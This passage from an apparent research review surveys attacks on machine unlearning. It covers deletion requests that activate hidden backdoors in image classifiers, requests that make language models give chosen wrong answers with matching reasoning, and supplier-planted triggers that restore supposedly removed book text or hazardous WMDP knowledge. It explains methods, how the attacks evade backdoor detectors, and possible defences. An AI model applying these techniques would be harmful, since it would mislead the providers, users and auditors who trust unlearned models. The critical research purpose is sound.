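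A bigger problem is that the results don't show how much of the success came from the deletions. An optimised pattern can often push images into a chosen class without any change to the model's weights. The random baseline used both random deletions and a random trigger, and Liu and colleagues don't report how well the optimised trigger worked before unlearning. The deletions seem to have contributed, because ASR rose with the size of the unlearning step and with the attacker's share of the data, while the cap on the trigger stayed the same. But the gap between 72.3% and 1.8% overstates their effect by an unknown amount. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) guard against this problem in a later attack by training their triggers so that a clean model still classifies the triggered images correctly.

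### Planting a weak trigger first

The other version of Liu and colleagues' attack gives clearer evidence, because the trigger is fixed before training. The attacker adds it to a few images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so an inspector would find no mislabelled images.

When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the trigger worked 37.4% of the time before unlearning. For an attacker holding 10% of the data, the chosen deletions raised this rate to 58.4%, while random deletions lowered it to 31.2%. For an attacker holding half the data, the rate was 86.3% after the chosen deletions and 26.7% after random ones. The trigger was the same for chosen and random deletions, so the choice of deletions must explain the difference.

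This version lets the attacker choose any trigger, but the trigger already works on more than a third of images, so it is only partly hidden. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as showing no obvious backdoor behaviour. They also ran two detectors, anti-backdoor learning (ABL) and backdoor defence via unlearning (BDU), to find the poisoned training images, and the attack success rate was still high afterwards.

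Deletion requests from honest users did little to weaken the attack. In a test without poisoning, where the attacker held 40% of the data, the attack success rate was still about 75% when 60% of the deleted images came from honest users. When the attacker planned for a different unlearning algorithm from the one the provider used, the success rate was 68% to 78%, compared with 81% to 88% when the attacker planned for the right one.

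Lack of access to the model was a greater obstacle. Without poisoning, and again with 40% of the data, a black-box attacker reached an attack success rate of 57% to 65% when the substitute model had the same architecture as the provider's. When the architectures differed, the rate ranged from 22.3% to 60.5%. Accuracy on clean inputs fell to between 70% and 85%, so these attacks would also have been easier to notice.

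### Who would own a tenth of the training data?

Liu and colleagues give no results for an attacker who holds less than 10% of the training data, although the attacker withdrew only a small part of what they held. At 10%, the attacker held 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and withdrew about 1,000 of them, so the rest mainly gave the attacker more images to choose from.

Such a share is plausible when a few parties supply the data, such as when five hospitals jointly train a diagnostic model or a start-up buys most of its labelled images from one firm. It is much less plausible for a service with thousands of contributors, unless one person controls many accounts. In the experiments, the attacker also had a random sample spread evenly across the classes. A real contributor's data would probably be less balanced, which might leave fewer useful images to withdraw.

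Liu and colleagues' attack without poisoning is best read as showing that deletion alone can help to create a backdoor. The camouflage attacks usually need a much smaller share of the data, but the attacker has to tamper with that data.

### Hiding a backdoor until the deletion

An attacker could submit angry reviews containing an odd phrase to the shop that sorts customer reviews, and label them positive. On their own, these would teach the model that the phrase means "positive". To mask this effect, the attacker adds more angry reviews containing the phrase, this time with the correct label. Because the phrase now appears with both labels, the model learns to give it little weight. If the attacker then has the correctly labelled reviews deleted, the only reviews left with the phrase are the mislabelled ones.

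The correctly labelled examples are the camouflage. According to *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025), *Hidden Poison* (Di and colleagues, 2022) introduced this design, but its attacker needed full access to the model. Three later attacks on image classifiers don't require full access.

*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* describes an attack called BAU, in which the attacker knows nothing about the model or the rest of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack used 300 poisoned images and 100 camouflage images, together less than 1% of the clean training set. The trigger, a small square in one corner, initially worked on 0.5% of test images from outside the target class. The provider then retrained the model from scratch as requests to delete the camouflage images came in. The trigger worked on 5% of test images after half the camouflage images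 were deleted, 58% after nine tenths were deleted, and 78% after all of them were deleted. A provider who checked the model after the first few requests would therefore have seen little sign of the attack.

A smaller version of BAU targets a single image. It used five poisoned copies of the image with added noise and 10 to 15 camouflage copies, and it raised the attack success rate on that image and others very close to it from 0 to 100% on all four datasets tested.

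Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024), in *UBA-Inf*, try to make each camouflage image more effective. They start with correctly labelled images that contain the trigger and make slight changes that should weaken the backdoor as much as possible. They choose these changes using an influence function, which estimates how a small change to one training example would alter the model's loss on another. This requires a substitute model and some data for the same task. In the experiments, the attacker's extra data came from 10% of the training set, which is a lot for someone who is supposed to be an ordinary user.

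On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 model and a simple patch as the trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 22% to 100% after full retraining, while clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. When Huang, Mao and Zhong rebuilt BAU with the same amount of injected data, its camouflage was less effective, and ASR was already 37% before deletion. They also tested continual training, where the provider keeps updating the model on new data and ordinary backdoors fade. The backdoor lasted about four times as long when it was activated by unlearning.

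The attacker in ReVeil needs no substitute model or extra data. Alam and colleagues make camouflage images by adding random noise to triggered images and labelling them correctly. On CIFAR-10, the camouflage reduced the average attack success rate across four kinds of trigger from 99% to 18%, and deleting it restored the rate to 99%. Results on the other three datasets were similar.

This method is simple, but the attacker has to add a lot of data. The main experiments used five camouflage images for every poisoned one. The attacker's additions came to 6% of the size of the clean dataset for the trigger that needed the least poison, and 60% for WaNet, which warps images slightly and needed the most. For a clean dataset of 50,000 images, 60% would be 30,000 added images.

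### Why exact unlearning restores the backdoor

Exact unlearning offers no protection against camouflage. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the honest data, $\mathcal{P}$ the poisoned examples and $\mathcal{C}$ the camouflage. Retraining without the camouflage gives

$$\text{Train}\big((\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{P}\cup\mathcal{C})\setminus\mathcal{C}\big)=\text{Train}(\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{P})$$

Unlearning the camouflage leaves an ordinary poisoned model. The provider has done exactly what the request asked, and by the formal definition of unlearning, the new model should contain the backdoor. ReVeil's results fit this, since the average attack success rate after unlearning was almost the same as in a model that never had any camouflage.

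Unlearning that only approximates full retraining can leave the attacker with a weaker backdoor. With UBA-Inf's patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 100% after full retraining but 80% and 84% after two approximate methods. Those methods also lowered the model's clean accuracy by about three points.

SISA makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it, because the attacker has to corrupt enough of the separate models to change their combined prediction. When the BAU experiments split the CIFAR-10 data into nine parts, the attacker needed 1,500 poisoned images instead of 300, and 1,000 camouflage images instead of 100. The split also lowered accuracy on clean images from 87% to 78%.

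Retraining should be far more effective against the version of Liu and colleagues' attack that doesn't use poisoning, since the remaining data would contain no trigger for the new model to learn. This is an inference, because they tested SISA only against the version with poisoning, where the chosen deletions still worked better than random ones.

A provider who discovers the poison may find only some of the poisoned examples, a case Schoepf (2024) studied in *Potion*. Retraining without the examples the provider found removed 41% of the poison's effect, because the new model learned the trigger from the rest. Schoepf's method, which works on the already trained model, removed 94%.

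### Requests that contain only unaltered images

Camouflage images contain the trigger, so a provider might find a request to delete them suspicious. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* describes an attack called UNCLEAN that avoids this problem because its deletion requests contain only clean images.

The attacker inserts the trigger into some images from the target class and some from the classes to be forgotten, without changing any labels. The model learns to connect the trigger with several classes, and these connections compete. The attacker then requests deletion of clean images from outside the target class. Unlearning those images weakens the classes they belong to, so the trigger's connection to the target class has less competition.

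With about 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 28% before unlearning. It rose to 79% after gradient ascent and to 93% after Fisher forgetting, which adjusts weights according to how much they matter to the forget set. The increase was smaller on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where gradient ascent raised ASR from 28% to 48%.

In these experiments, the model classified none of the forget-set images correctly after Fisher forgetting. That differs from an ordinary privacy request, where a model retrained without one person's photographs of dogs would still recognise most of them, because it would have learned about dogs from everyone else's. Zero accuracy looks more like the removal of a whole class, which few providers would do at a contributor's request. The models were also weak to begin with, at about 71% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images they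 were meant to retain and 40% on those from STL-10, another dataset.

Zhao, Li and colleagues also object that UNCLEAN's forget set isn't limited to records the attacker submitted, so a provider who matched each request against the requester's own contributions could refuse it. Their own attack is designed to pass this check, because the attacker asks to delete only camouflage images that they contributed and the model trained on. Every image keeps its correct label. The researchers report that their backdoor is better hidden before deletion and stronger afterwards than those of earlier attacks. *BadFU* (2025) follows a similar rule in federated learning, where participants train on their own data and share model updates. It requests deletion only of data that was used in training.

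The reported attack success rates, 83% for UNCLEAN and 45% for Liu and colleagues' attack, are also hard to compare. The 45% matches Liu and colleagues' result for an attacker who poisoned 0.5% of the data, while UNCLEAN poisoned about 5%.

The table compares the four attacks that combine tampered training data with a later deletion request and have full CIFAR-10 figures. Attack success rate (ASR) is always the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. The models and triggers differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

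| Attack | What the attacker needs besides contributing data | Tampered data, relative to the clean training set | ASR before and after unlearning | Unlearning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAU | Nothing | 0.8% | 0.5% → 78% | Full retraining |
| UBA-Inf, patch trigger | Substitute model and extra data | 1.6% | 22% → 100% | Full retraining |
| ReVeil, average of four triggers | Nothing | 6% to 60% | 18% → 99% | Exact unlearning |
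| UNCLEAN | Substitute model, and clean images to put in the request | About 5% | 28% → 93% | Fisher forgetting |

### Checking the model before and after

Backdoor detectors commonly search for a small pattern that pushes images of every kind into one class. Neural Cleanse, the best-known detector of this type, scores each class and flags a backdoor at about 2. BAU's models averaged 1.06 before deletion. UBA-Inf's camouflage also evaded Neural Cleanse and two similar detectors. ReVeil evaded three detectors when it had enough camouflage, but all three could catch its patch trigger on CIFAR-10 when it used only one camouflage image per poisoned image. Camouflage likely helps because a trigger that rarely works leaves little for a detector to find.

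After the deletion, scanners can detect a simple trigger again. They flagged UBA-Inf's patch trigger in the fully retrained model, and fine-tuning on clean data cut its attack success rate from 100% to 10%. A provider who scans only before release therefore misses the stage at which the backdoor is easiest to find. Repeating the scan after every deletion takes a lot of computing, though, and can still miss a better trigger. When Huang, Mao and Zhong used one called Narcissus, the scanners missed it even after unlearning, and fine-tuning the retrained model left the attack success rate at 90%. Screening the deletion requests instead takes less computing, but in their tests it worked on some datasets and failed on others.

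UNCLEAN was harder to detect because its trigger is linked to more than one class. Neural Cleanse never identified the true target class. The most effective defence was I-BAU, which searches for small changes to the input that affect the model too strongly and trains the model to ignore them. Defenders can use it without knowing which class the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate after unlearning from 93% to 59%.

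An attacker might also use unlearning to erase evidence of an attack. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) studies backdoors that the attacker removes by unlearning after the attack, so that later checks of the model won't find them.

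## Can a request flip a language model's answers and its reasoning?

Chen and colleagues used removal requests to make language models give wrong answers to chosen questions and write reasoning that supported those answers. Their attacker, unlike those who target image classifiers, doesn't need to have supplied any training data, and the attack creates no trigger. This is the most direct test so far of what a requester could do to a language model, but the attacks targeted only 20 inputs, and all the models had received extra training (fine-tuning) on the task under attack.

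The main task was judging whether a film review is positive or negative. In the example from Chen and colleagues, the model at first classifies a negative review correctly and gives sensible reasons. After the malicious unlearning, it classifies the same review as positive and cites words in the review such as "superior" as evidence. A user who checked the reasoning would find that it matched the answer.

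Chen and colleagues also show a failed attempt in which the answer changed to positive but the reasoning still followed the correct pattern, a contradiction that a careful reader could notice. Unlearning without malicious intent can cause a similar mismatch. In *R-TOFU*, a benchmark for unlearning in reasoning models, Yoon, Jeung and No found that methods aimed only at the final answer leave substantial traces of the forgotten material in the reasoning. An attacker who wants the answer and the reasoning to agree therefore has to target both.

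### Why this is hard to optimise

Suppose the attacker has $n$ target inputs. For input $x_i$, with correct answer $y_i$, the unlearned model writes reasoning $r_i$ and then an answer $a_i$. Write $J(r_i,a_i)$ for the judge model's score of how well the reasoning fits the answer, and $\tau$ for the threshold it must pass. The attack success rate (ASR) described earlier is then

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_i\neq y_i]\;\mathbf{1}[J(r_i,a_i)>\tau]$$

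where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If 12 of 20 answers are wrong and the judge accepts the reasoning for nine of them, the ASR is 45%. With a stricter threshold the judge might accept only five, and the ASR would be 25%.

The attacker wants the forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ that makes this rate as high as possible after the provider has unlearned it:

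$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_f}\;\text{ASR}\big(\theta_u\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta_u=\text{Unlearn}(\theta,\mathcal{D}_f)$$

Chen and colleagues call this a bi-level problem because one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker chooses the request, and the provider's unlearning then determines the weights.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to follow slopes, as in training, but the ASR has no useful slope. A change in the weights might raise the probability of "positive" from 10% to 40%, but the model would still answer "negative" and the ASR would stay at zero, so the attacker couldn't tell that the change had helped. The judge makes this worse because it scores finished text, so the attacker can't calculate how a slightly different set of weights would have changed the score.

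There are also far too many possible requests to try. Even with only 1,000 training examples, there would be about $10^{85}$ ways to choose 50 of them.

### A substitute the attacker can optimise

Chen and colleagues replace the ASR with a loss that changes smoothly. For each target input, the attacker specifies a wrong answer $a_i^*$ and some reasoning $r_i^*$ that supports it. In simplified form, the loss measures how unlikely the model is to write them:

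$$\ell_t(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta\big(r_i^*,a_i^*\mid x_i\big)$$

This loss falls whenever the attacker's text becomes even slightly more likely, so the attacker can measure progress long before any answer flips. The search also no longer needs a judge, because the attacker has already decided what the reasoning should look like.

Long reasoning causes a further difficulty because most of its words have little to do with the verdict. If only four tokens in a 200-token target text decide whether the review comes out positive, they supply just 2% of the terms in the loss. The search could lower the loss considerably by making the model better at imitating the attacker's phrasing, without changing the verdict. Chen and colleagues address this by adding an objective for a few influential tokens that guide the rest of the text. This makes sense because a language model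 chooses each token based on those before it. Once it has written that a review contains a positive statement, a positive verdict is the natural continuation.

Getting coherent reasoning may be easier than the formal problem suggests. In *DecepChain*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to reach wrong answers through plausible reasoning, and noticed that a strong model's ordinary mistakes are often already fluent and consistent from step to step. If this also holds after unlearning, an attacker who can push the model towards the wrong answer gets much of the supporting argument without extra work.

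The attacker then selects the forget data by gradient alignment, choosing examples whose unlearning update lowers $\ell_t$. To avoid trying every combination, Chen and colleagues relax the selection in the same way as Liu and colleagues did with images. *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025) describes the same relaxation in work on malicious deletion requests by Zhao, Qian and colleagues, which came before either attack. Chen and colleagues also use a formula to estimate the weights after unlearning, so the attacker doesn't have to run the whole unlearning procedure for every candidate request.

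### Real examples or altered ones

The exact attack deletes only genuine training examples, so the attacker can only choose which ones. The adversarial attack, as Chen and colleagues call it, adds tokens to the examples. These tokens change each example's gradient, so the attacker can adjust an update that points in roughly the right direction instead of having to find examples that already produce the right one. Chen and colleagues attribute the adversarial attack's greater success to the limited choice of genuine examples.

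The added tokens appear only in the unlearning request. After the unlearning, a user submits the targeted review unaltered, and the model gets it wrong. Because the attack needs no trigger, it isn't a backdoor as defined earlier, and a scanner that searches for triggers would find nothing.

The lack of a trigger also limits the attack. The attacker must choose the target inputs before sending the request, whereas a backdoor trigger can be added to any text later. The attack could work on a review already online or a standard question that many people ask in the same words, but it is much less useful against inputs the attacker can't predict.

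Both versions give the provider something to check. The exact attack passes any test of whether the model trained on the examples, but the attacker chooses them from the whole training set, so a provider could leave far fewer to choose from by accepting only the requester's own records. The adversarial attack avoids that restriction but leaves altered text in the request. Huang and colleagues had little success filtering out altered images without rejecting honest requests. But computed strings of tokens are often gibberish, so altered text might be easier to screen than altered images, unless the attacker also made the strings look natural.

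### The experiments

Chen and colleagues attacked three reasoning models: Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B, Skywork-OR1-7B and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B. The number at the end of each name is the model's weight count in billions. The researchers also attacked two ordinary language models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with seven billion weights each.

The film reviews came from SST-2. Attackers without access to the real training data used a second sentiment dataset, made of Twitter posts. STAR-1 is a set of about 1,000 examples meant to make reasoning models safer, and TOFU is the benchmark about invented authors. The requests covered between 1% and 10% of the training data, and the provider carried them out with variants of gradient ascent (GA) or with RMU.

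| Attacker's aim | Model | Data | Unlearning | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer with matching reasoning | Both Skywork models | SST-2, 1% to 5% deleted | GA | At 5%, the adversarial attack's ASR was three times that of random tokens |
| Worse reasoning with the answer preserved | Nemotron | STAR-1, 2% to 10% deleted | Several methods | Loss of overlap with the reference reasoning rose from 0.4 to 0.7 |
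| Worse answers to chosen questions | Llama 2 and Mistral | TOFU | GA and RMU | For Mistral with RMU, a loss of nearly 1, against about 0.38 for random deletions |
| Wrong answer with matching reasoning, without access to the target model | All three reasoning models | Attack built on Twitter posts, target trained on SST-2, 5% deleted | GA | Normalised ASR of 0.85 and 0.94 in the two cases singled out |

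Only the first and last rows concern flipped answers. The other two show that a request can damage a model's output on chosen inputs, which is easier than flipping its answers.

### How often did the answers flip?

In the main experiment, both versions of the attack beat their random baselines on both models at every deletion rate, and larger requests worked better. Such a consistent difference is unlikely to be luck.

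The threefold advantage could describe a weak attack or a strong one. An attack that flipped six of the 20 answers would have tripled the rate of a baseline that flipped two, and so would an attack that flipped 18 when the baseline flipped six. With only 20 targets, each one changes the success rate by five percentage points, and the margin of error is wide. If an attack succeeds on six of 20 inputs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar inputs runs from about 12% to 54%.

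It may seem odd that random requests succeed at all. The model can make mistakes that have nothing to do with the attack, and gradient ascent is a rough procedure that causes more of them. A success rate that counts every wrong answer includes both kinds. Shen and colleagues use a measure that avoids part of this problem:

$$\text{relative attack score}=\frac{\max(A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{attack}},\,0)}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

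Here $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's accuracy on normal inputs and $A_{\text{attack}}$ is its accuracy under attack. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the score is one third. Counting every wrong answer would instead give a success rate of 40%. The same calculation would work for a malicious removal request, using accuracy on the target inputs before and after unlearning.

The two random baselines control for different factors. For the adversarial attack, the baseline used the same forget set and added as many random tokens as the attack did. The threefold advantage must therefore come from the choice of tokens, rather than the choice of examples or the mere presence of strange text.

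For the exact attack, the baseline deleted the same number of randomly chosen training examples. This is a weaker comparison because sentiment has only two labels. A random selection normally contains both positive and negative reviews, and the effects of forgetting them partly cancel out. An attacker who wanted the model to label negative reviews as positive could ask the provider to forget many negative ones, without computing any gradients. The random baseline can't show how much better the attack's selected examples were than this simpler request.

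The crude request would probably also make the model misjudge many reviews the attacker didn't care about. A success rate measured on 20 targets can't show whether the request changed only those answers or made the model more likely to answer "positive" in general. A tester can check this by measuring accuracy on other reviews of the same kind, separately for each label.

### How convincing was the reasoning?

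The judge in these experiments scored whether the reasoning was consistent with the answer, which is a lower standard than whether it would fool somebody. For example, if a critic calls a film "far from superior", the model might explain that the review is positive because the word "superior" expresses approval. That explanation is consistent with the answer, but anyone who had read the review would see that it was wrong.

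A person who relies on a model to sort thousands of reviews may never look at the originals, so consistent nonsense could still do harm. But testing whether the reasoning is convincing requires human readers, and Chen and colleagues relied on one model's score. In a study by Shen and colleagues, both people and language models found deceptive reasoning hard to tell from ordinary reasoning. However, the attacker in that study controls the model's later training and makes it respond to a trigger. The result shows how persuasive a model's wrong reasoning can be, but not whether a removal request can produce reasoning that persuasive.

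### Spoiling the reasoning or the answer

Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse of the main attack, leaving the final answer intact and damaging the reasoning. This could matter where people or other programs monitor a model by reading its reasoning. A test that graded only final answers would miss the damage.

They measured the damage with ROUGE-L recall, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's text and a reference text, and divides its length by that of the reference. If $R_0$ is the score before the attack and $R_1$ the score afterwards, then

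$$\text{degradation}=\frac{R_0-R_1}{R_0}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{preservation}=\frac{R_1}{R_0}$$

In one set of tests on STAR-1, the reasoning kept 60% of its original overlap with the reference when 2% of the data was deleted, but only 30% when 10% was deleted (degradation scores of 0.4 and 0.7). The final answers matched their references slightly better than before, with preservation scores that stayed above 1.

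ROUGE-L compares wording, so it is an unreliable guide to whether reasoning has got worse. Against the reference sentence "The film is dull and far too long", the sentence "The film is long and far from dull" scores 0.63 because it shares five of the eight words in the same order, although it is much more favorable to the film. "This movie drags and bores" means nearly the same as the reference but scores 0.13. A model whose reasoning changed from the 0.63 sentence to the 0.13 one would appear badly damaged, even though its meaning had moved closer to the reference. The fall on STAR-1 therefore shows that the request changed the reasoning a lot, but not that the new reasoning was wrong or misleading.

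By the same measure, the largest effect on an ordinary language model came when the provider used RMU on Mistral. The attacker's choice of deletions removed almost all of the overlap on the targeted questions, while random deletions removed a little over a third. This is evidence that the problem isn't confined to gradient ascent. However, the model lost the ability to answer and didn't switch to a particular wrong answer. Because RMU's direction is usually random, an attacker has little obvious control over what the model produces instead.

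Making a model fail on a chosen question also takes less skill than changing its answer to a chosen alternative. The attacker only has to find training examples that resemble the target, because raising the loss on those tends to raise it on the target too. Similar examples are easy to find in TOFU, which has 20 questions about each of its invented authors. The result would be much less surprising if the selected deletions were mostly other questions about the same authors than if they were about different authors.

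### Attacking a model without seeing it

In the black-box test, the attacker knows neither the target model's architecture nor its training data. Chen and colleagues built the request using one reasoning model and the Twitter posts, then applied it to a different model trained on film reviews. They report a score of 0.85 for a request built on Nemotron and used against Skywork-OR1-7B, and 0.94 for one built on Skywork-OR1-7B and used against Nemotron.

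Chen and colleagues normalised these scores by dividing each success rate by the highest one in the comparison, so 0.94 means 94% of that highest rate. If the highest rate was 90%, the attack succeeded about 85% of the time, and if it was 30%, about 28% of the time. The scores show that the attack's success rate fell little when it was moved to another model, but they don't show how often it succeeded on either model.

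The two models are also similar despite their different names, since both descend from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Transfer between them is encouraging for an attacker who can guess which open model a company has adapted. Transfer to or from the Skywork model built on Llama is a harder test and is more relevant to a company that keeps its choice of model secret.

Some of the effect may not depend on careful targeting. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that unlearning becomes unstable and overall performance falls when a forget set doesn't match what the model has learned. This happens even without malicious intent. The target model never trained on the Twitter posts used to build the attack, so a request built from them could cause some wrong answers just by damaging the model. Sending the same model an equally unfamiliar but unoptimised request would test this.

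### Would it work on a commercial model?

Because the experiments used fine-tuned models, they are a better guide to some providers than to others. They resemble the situation of a firm that takes an open model, trains it further for one job such as sorting reviews, and then accepts removal requests for that extra data. There, 5% of the examples may account for much of what the model learned about the job. A general-purpose chatbot, by contrast, has learned about sentiment from an enormous range of text, and one person's request would cover a tiny fraction of it. The attack may be much weaker against such a chatbot, although no experiment has tested this.

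Even for the smaller firm, 5% is a lot for one person to withdraw. SST-2's standard training set has about 67,000 short texts, so a 5% request would cover more than 3,000 of them, and the provider would have good reason to check who sent it. An attacker could spread the deletions over many accounts, but the provider might then process them in separate batches, and the attack would have to work through a series of updates instead of one.

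Chen and colleagues didn't test negative preference optimization (NPO) either, so their results can't settle whether its shrinking updates would blunt the attack.

### Related attacks

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the attack on reasoning models. Li, Zhu and colleagues didn't mention the attack when they reviewed earlier attacks on unlearning in November 2026. Their own request-only attack doesn't control which wrong answer the model gives or the reasoning behind it.

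Chen and colleagues claim to be the first to attack unlearning in reasoning models, not in language models generally. *Refusal Is Not an Option*, by Song, Kim and colleagues, had already shown that malicious removal requests can make a language model less likely to refuse harmful instructions.

Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, had also attacked ordinary language models through the text of a removal request. Their requester needs less access than Chen and colleagues' white-box attacker, because the attack requires neither gradients nor control over the unlearning algorithm. The requester rewords some of the forget data so that certain everyday words appear more often, and the model learns to act as if it doesn't know the answer when a question contains those words. In one test on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, average ROUGE-L recall on questions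 containing the words was 0.68 after normal unlearning and 0.16 after the malicious request. Recall on questions without the words didn't fall.

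## Can unlearning leave a hidden trigger in a language model?

An attacker who runs the unlearning can produce a language model that seems to have forgotten something but recalls it when the prompt contains a trigger. An outside requester controls much less. In Ren and colleagues' attack, everyday words also work as a trigger, but they only stop the model from answering properly.

### A model that forgets until it sees the trigger

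In Shang and colleagues' study, the supplier wants the model to match an honestly unlearned one when the trigger is absent, match the original when the trigger is present, and stay useful for everything else.

Making a model forget an answer but still give it when a trigger is present is difficult, because the prompts with and without the trigger are almost identical. The supplier adds triggered copies of some forget-set examples to the data the model is supposed to retain. This trains the model both to forget an answer and to keep it, with only the trigger to distinguish the two cases. Most backdoors teach a model something new, but this one preserves access to knowledge already in the weights.

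Shang and colleagues ran their main tests on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning. In its books version, a model with seven billion weights must forget the Harry Potter novels it was trained on. When they asked a backdoored model which class Professor McGonagall taught, it answered "Gryffindor", the name of a school house. When they put the trigger before the same question, it correctly answered "Transfiguration".

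The table gives two scores out of 100. Knowledge memorisation measures how well the model answers questions about the books, and verbatim recall measures how closely its continuation of a passage matches the original wording.

| Model | Knowledge, no trigger | Knowledge, with trigger | Verbatim, no trigger | Verbatim, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.83 | 46.28 | 99.70 | 99.70 |
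| Honest NPO | 23.93 | 23.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Backdoored NPO | 24.42 | 55.52 | 0.02 | 90.71 |
| Honest RMU | 18.70 | 18.70 | 6.19 | 6.21 |
| Backdoored RMU | 27.48 | 44.83 | 10.87 | 67.33 |

Testing the backdoored NPO model without the trigger would give almost the same scores as testing an NPO model without a backdoor. When the trigger was present, the backdoored model answered questions about the books better than the original model did, so the backdoor training may have strengthened that knowledge as well as preserved it.

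The backdoor is less well hidden with RMU, because the backdoored model retains noticeably more of the text it was supposed to forget than the honest one does, even without the trigger. MUSE also has a privacy score, ideally zero, which tests whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on that text. Honest RMU scored 0.8 and backdoored RMU scored -26.3, which might make a careful tester suspicious. But with NPO, the backdoored model scored closer to zero than the honest one (-7.9 against -25.1).

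Results on news articles were weaker. With NPO, the trigger raised verbatim recall from 0.8 to 40.7, compared with 56.3 for the original model. With RMU, recall rose only from 22.7 to 33.6, and knowledge memorisation barely changed. Honest unlearning with NPO didn't work well on this dataset either, reducing knowledge memorisation only from 63.7 to 56.6, which left little for a trigger to restore.

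### Recovering hazardous knowledge

A supplier could also claim to have removed knowledge useful for biological or computer attacks. Shang and colleagues tested this with the multiple-choice questions from WMDP, on which guessing scores about 25%. The two right-hand columns show the backdoored models' accuracy without and then with the trigger.

| Model and subject | Original | Backdoored RMU | Backdoored NPO |
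|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 67.14% | 31.58% → 58.13% | 29.07% → 38.65% |
| Zephyr-7B, computer security | 40.68% | 29.74% → 37.90% | 27.63% → 31.91% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, biology | 80.54% | 34.57% → 69.78% | 42.44% → 62.74% |

On biology, the trigger restored about three quarters of the accuracy that the smaller RMU model had lost, but only about a quarter for NPO. On the books, NPO was more vulnerable, so neither method was consistently safer.

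The computer security results are much less convincing. The trigger raised the backdoored NPO model's accuracy by 4.3 points, but the same phrase raised accuracy by 3.7 points in an RMU model with no backdoor. A change of about four points may therefore be mostly the ordinary effect of adding a few words to a prompt.

The backdoored models also lost a little general ability. Zephyr scored 57.5% on MMLU after ordinary RMU and 54.0% after backdoored RMU. Someone who downloads the backdoored model has no version without the backdoor to compare it with, unless they repeat the unlearning themselves. The Qwen results show that the attack isn't limited to the smallest models, although Qwen-2.5-14B is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

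### Why the start of the prompt matters

The trigger's position turned out to matter much more than its wording, which Shang and colleagues explain by the way language models use attention. Attention is the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In simplified form, the result for token $i$ is

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}=1$$

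Here $v_j$ is the value vector, a list of numbers that the model computes from token $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, which sets how much token $i$ draws on token $j$. The weights must add up to one even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. Models tend to put much of this weight on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, whatever those tokens mean. Since every later token can draw on them, a trigger at the start of the prompt can influence the whole answer.

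Shang and colleagues trained separate NPO models with the trigger at the start, in the middle or at the end of the prompt. They tried three kinds of trigger: a short meaningful phrase, a string of symbols, and an instruction about how to reason. For all three kinds, a trigger at the start brought verbatim recall back to between 57 and 91, while recall stayed below 2 with the trigger in the middle or at the end.

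A more direct test blocked all attention to the first eight tokens while the backdoored model was running, without changing its weights. Verbatim recall with the trigger fell from 90.71 to 0.14. Knowledge memorisation fell from 55.52 to 40.77 with the trigger and rose from 24.42 to 32.85 without it, so the trigger's advantage on questions about the books shrank from 31 points to 8. Performance on retained material fell by only about two points.

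This is good evidence that the backdoor depends on the sinks. It would be stronger with the same test on the original model, because blocking the sinks might make any model worse at reciting long passages. If so, the backdoor would explain only part of the collapse in verbatim recall.

The role of the value vectors is less clear. In the basic version of the attack, the value vectors of the first tokens were longer than in the original model, and Shang and colleagues suggest that this extra length helps carry the trigger's signal. But a version they built with a penalty that keeps the lengths close to normal had higher verbatim recall with the trigger, at 90.71 compared with 70.60, so the extra length doesn't seem necessary for the attack to work.

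Shang and colleagues also argue that this sensitivity to position is specific to unlearning. When they planted ordinary backdoors in a Llama 2 chat model, the trigger worked about equally well in any position. For example, a trigger that made the model refuse requests succeeded at least 98% of the time wherever they put it. However, refusing a request is much simpler than reciting a novel, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference.

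### How practical is the supplier's attack?

Placing three unrelated tokens before the trigger cut verbatim recall from 90.71 to 1.41. Many applications put their own instructions before the user's text, so a trigger typed by the user would no longer be at the start. The attack as tested would probably fail in those applications unless the supplier knew the application's format and trained for it, but no experiment has checked this.

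Changing the trigger's wording reduced verbatim recall much less. Recall stayed at about 89 when Shang and colleagues reworded or abbreviated the trigger, so a filter that blocked one exact phrase would be easy to get around.

The danger is that a company trusts the supplier's claim that the knowledge was removed, and then unknowingly provides a publisher's books, or information about dangerous viruses, to anyone who has the trigger. The supplier doesn't need a backdoor to get the knowledge, because it already has the original model, and often anyone else can download that model too.

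### An unlearning loss inside an ordinary backdoor attack

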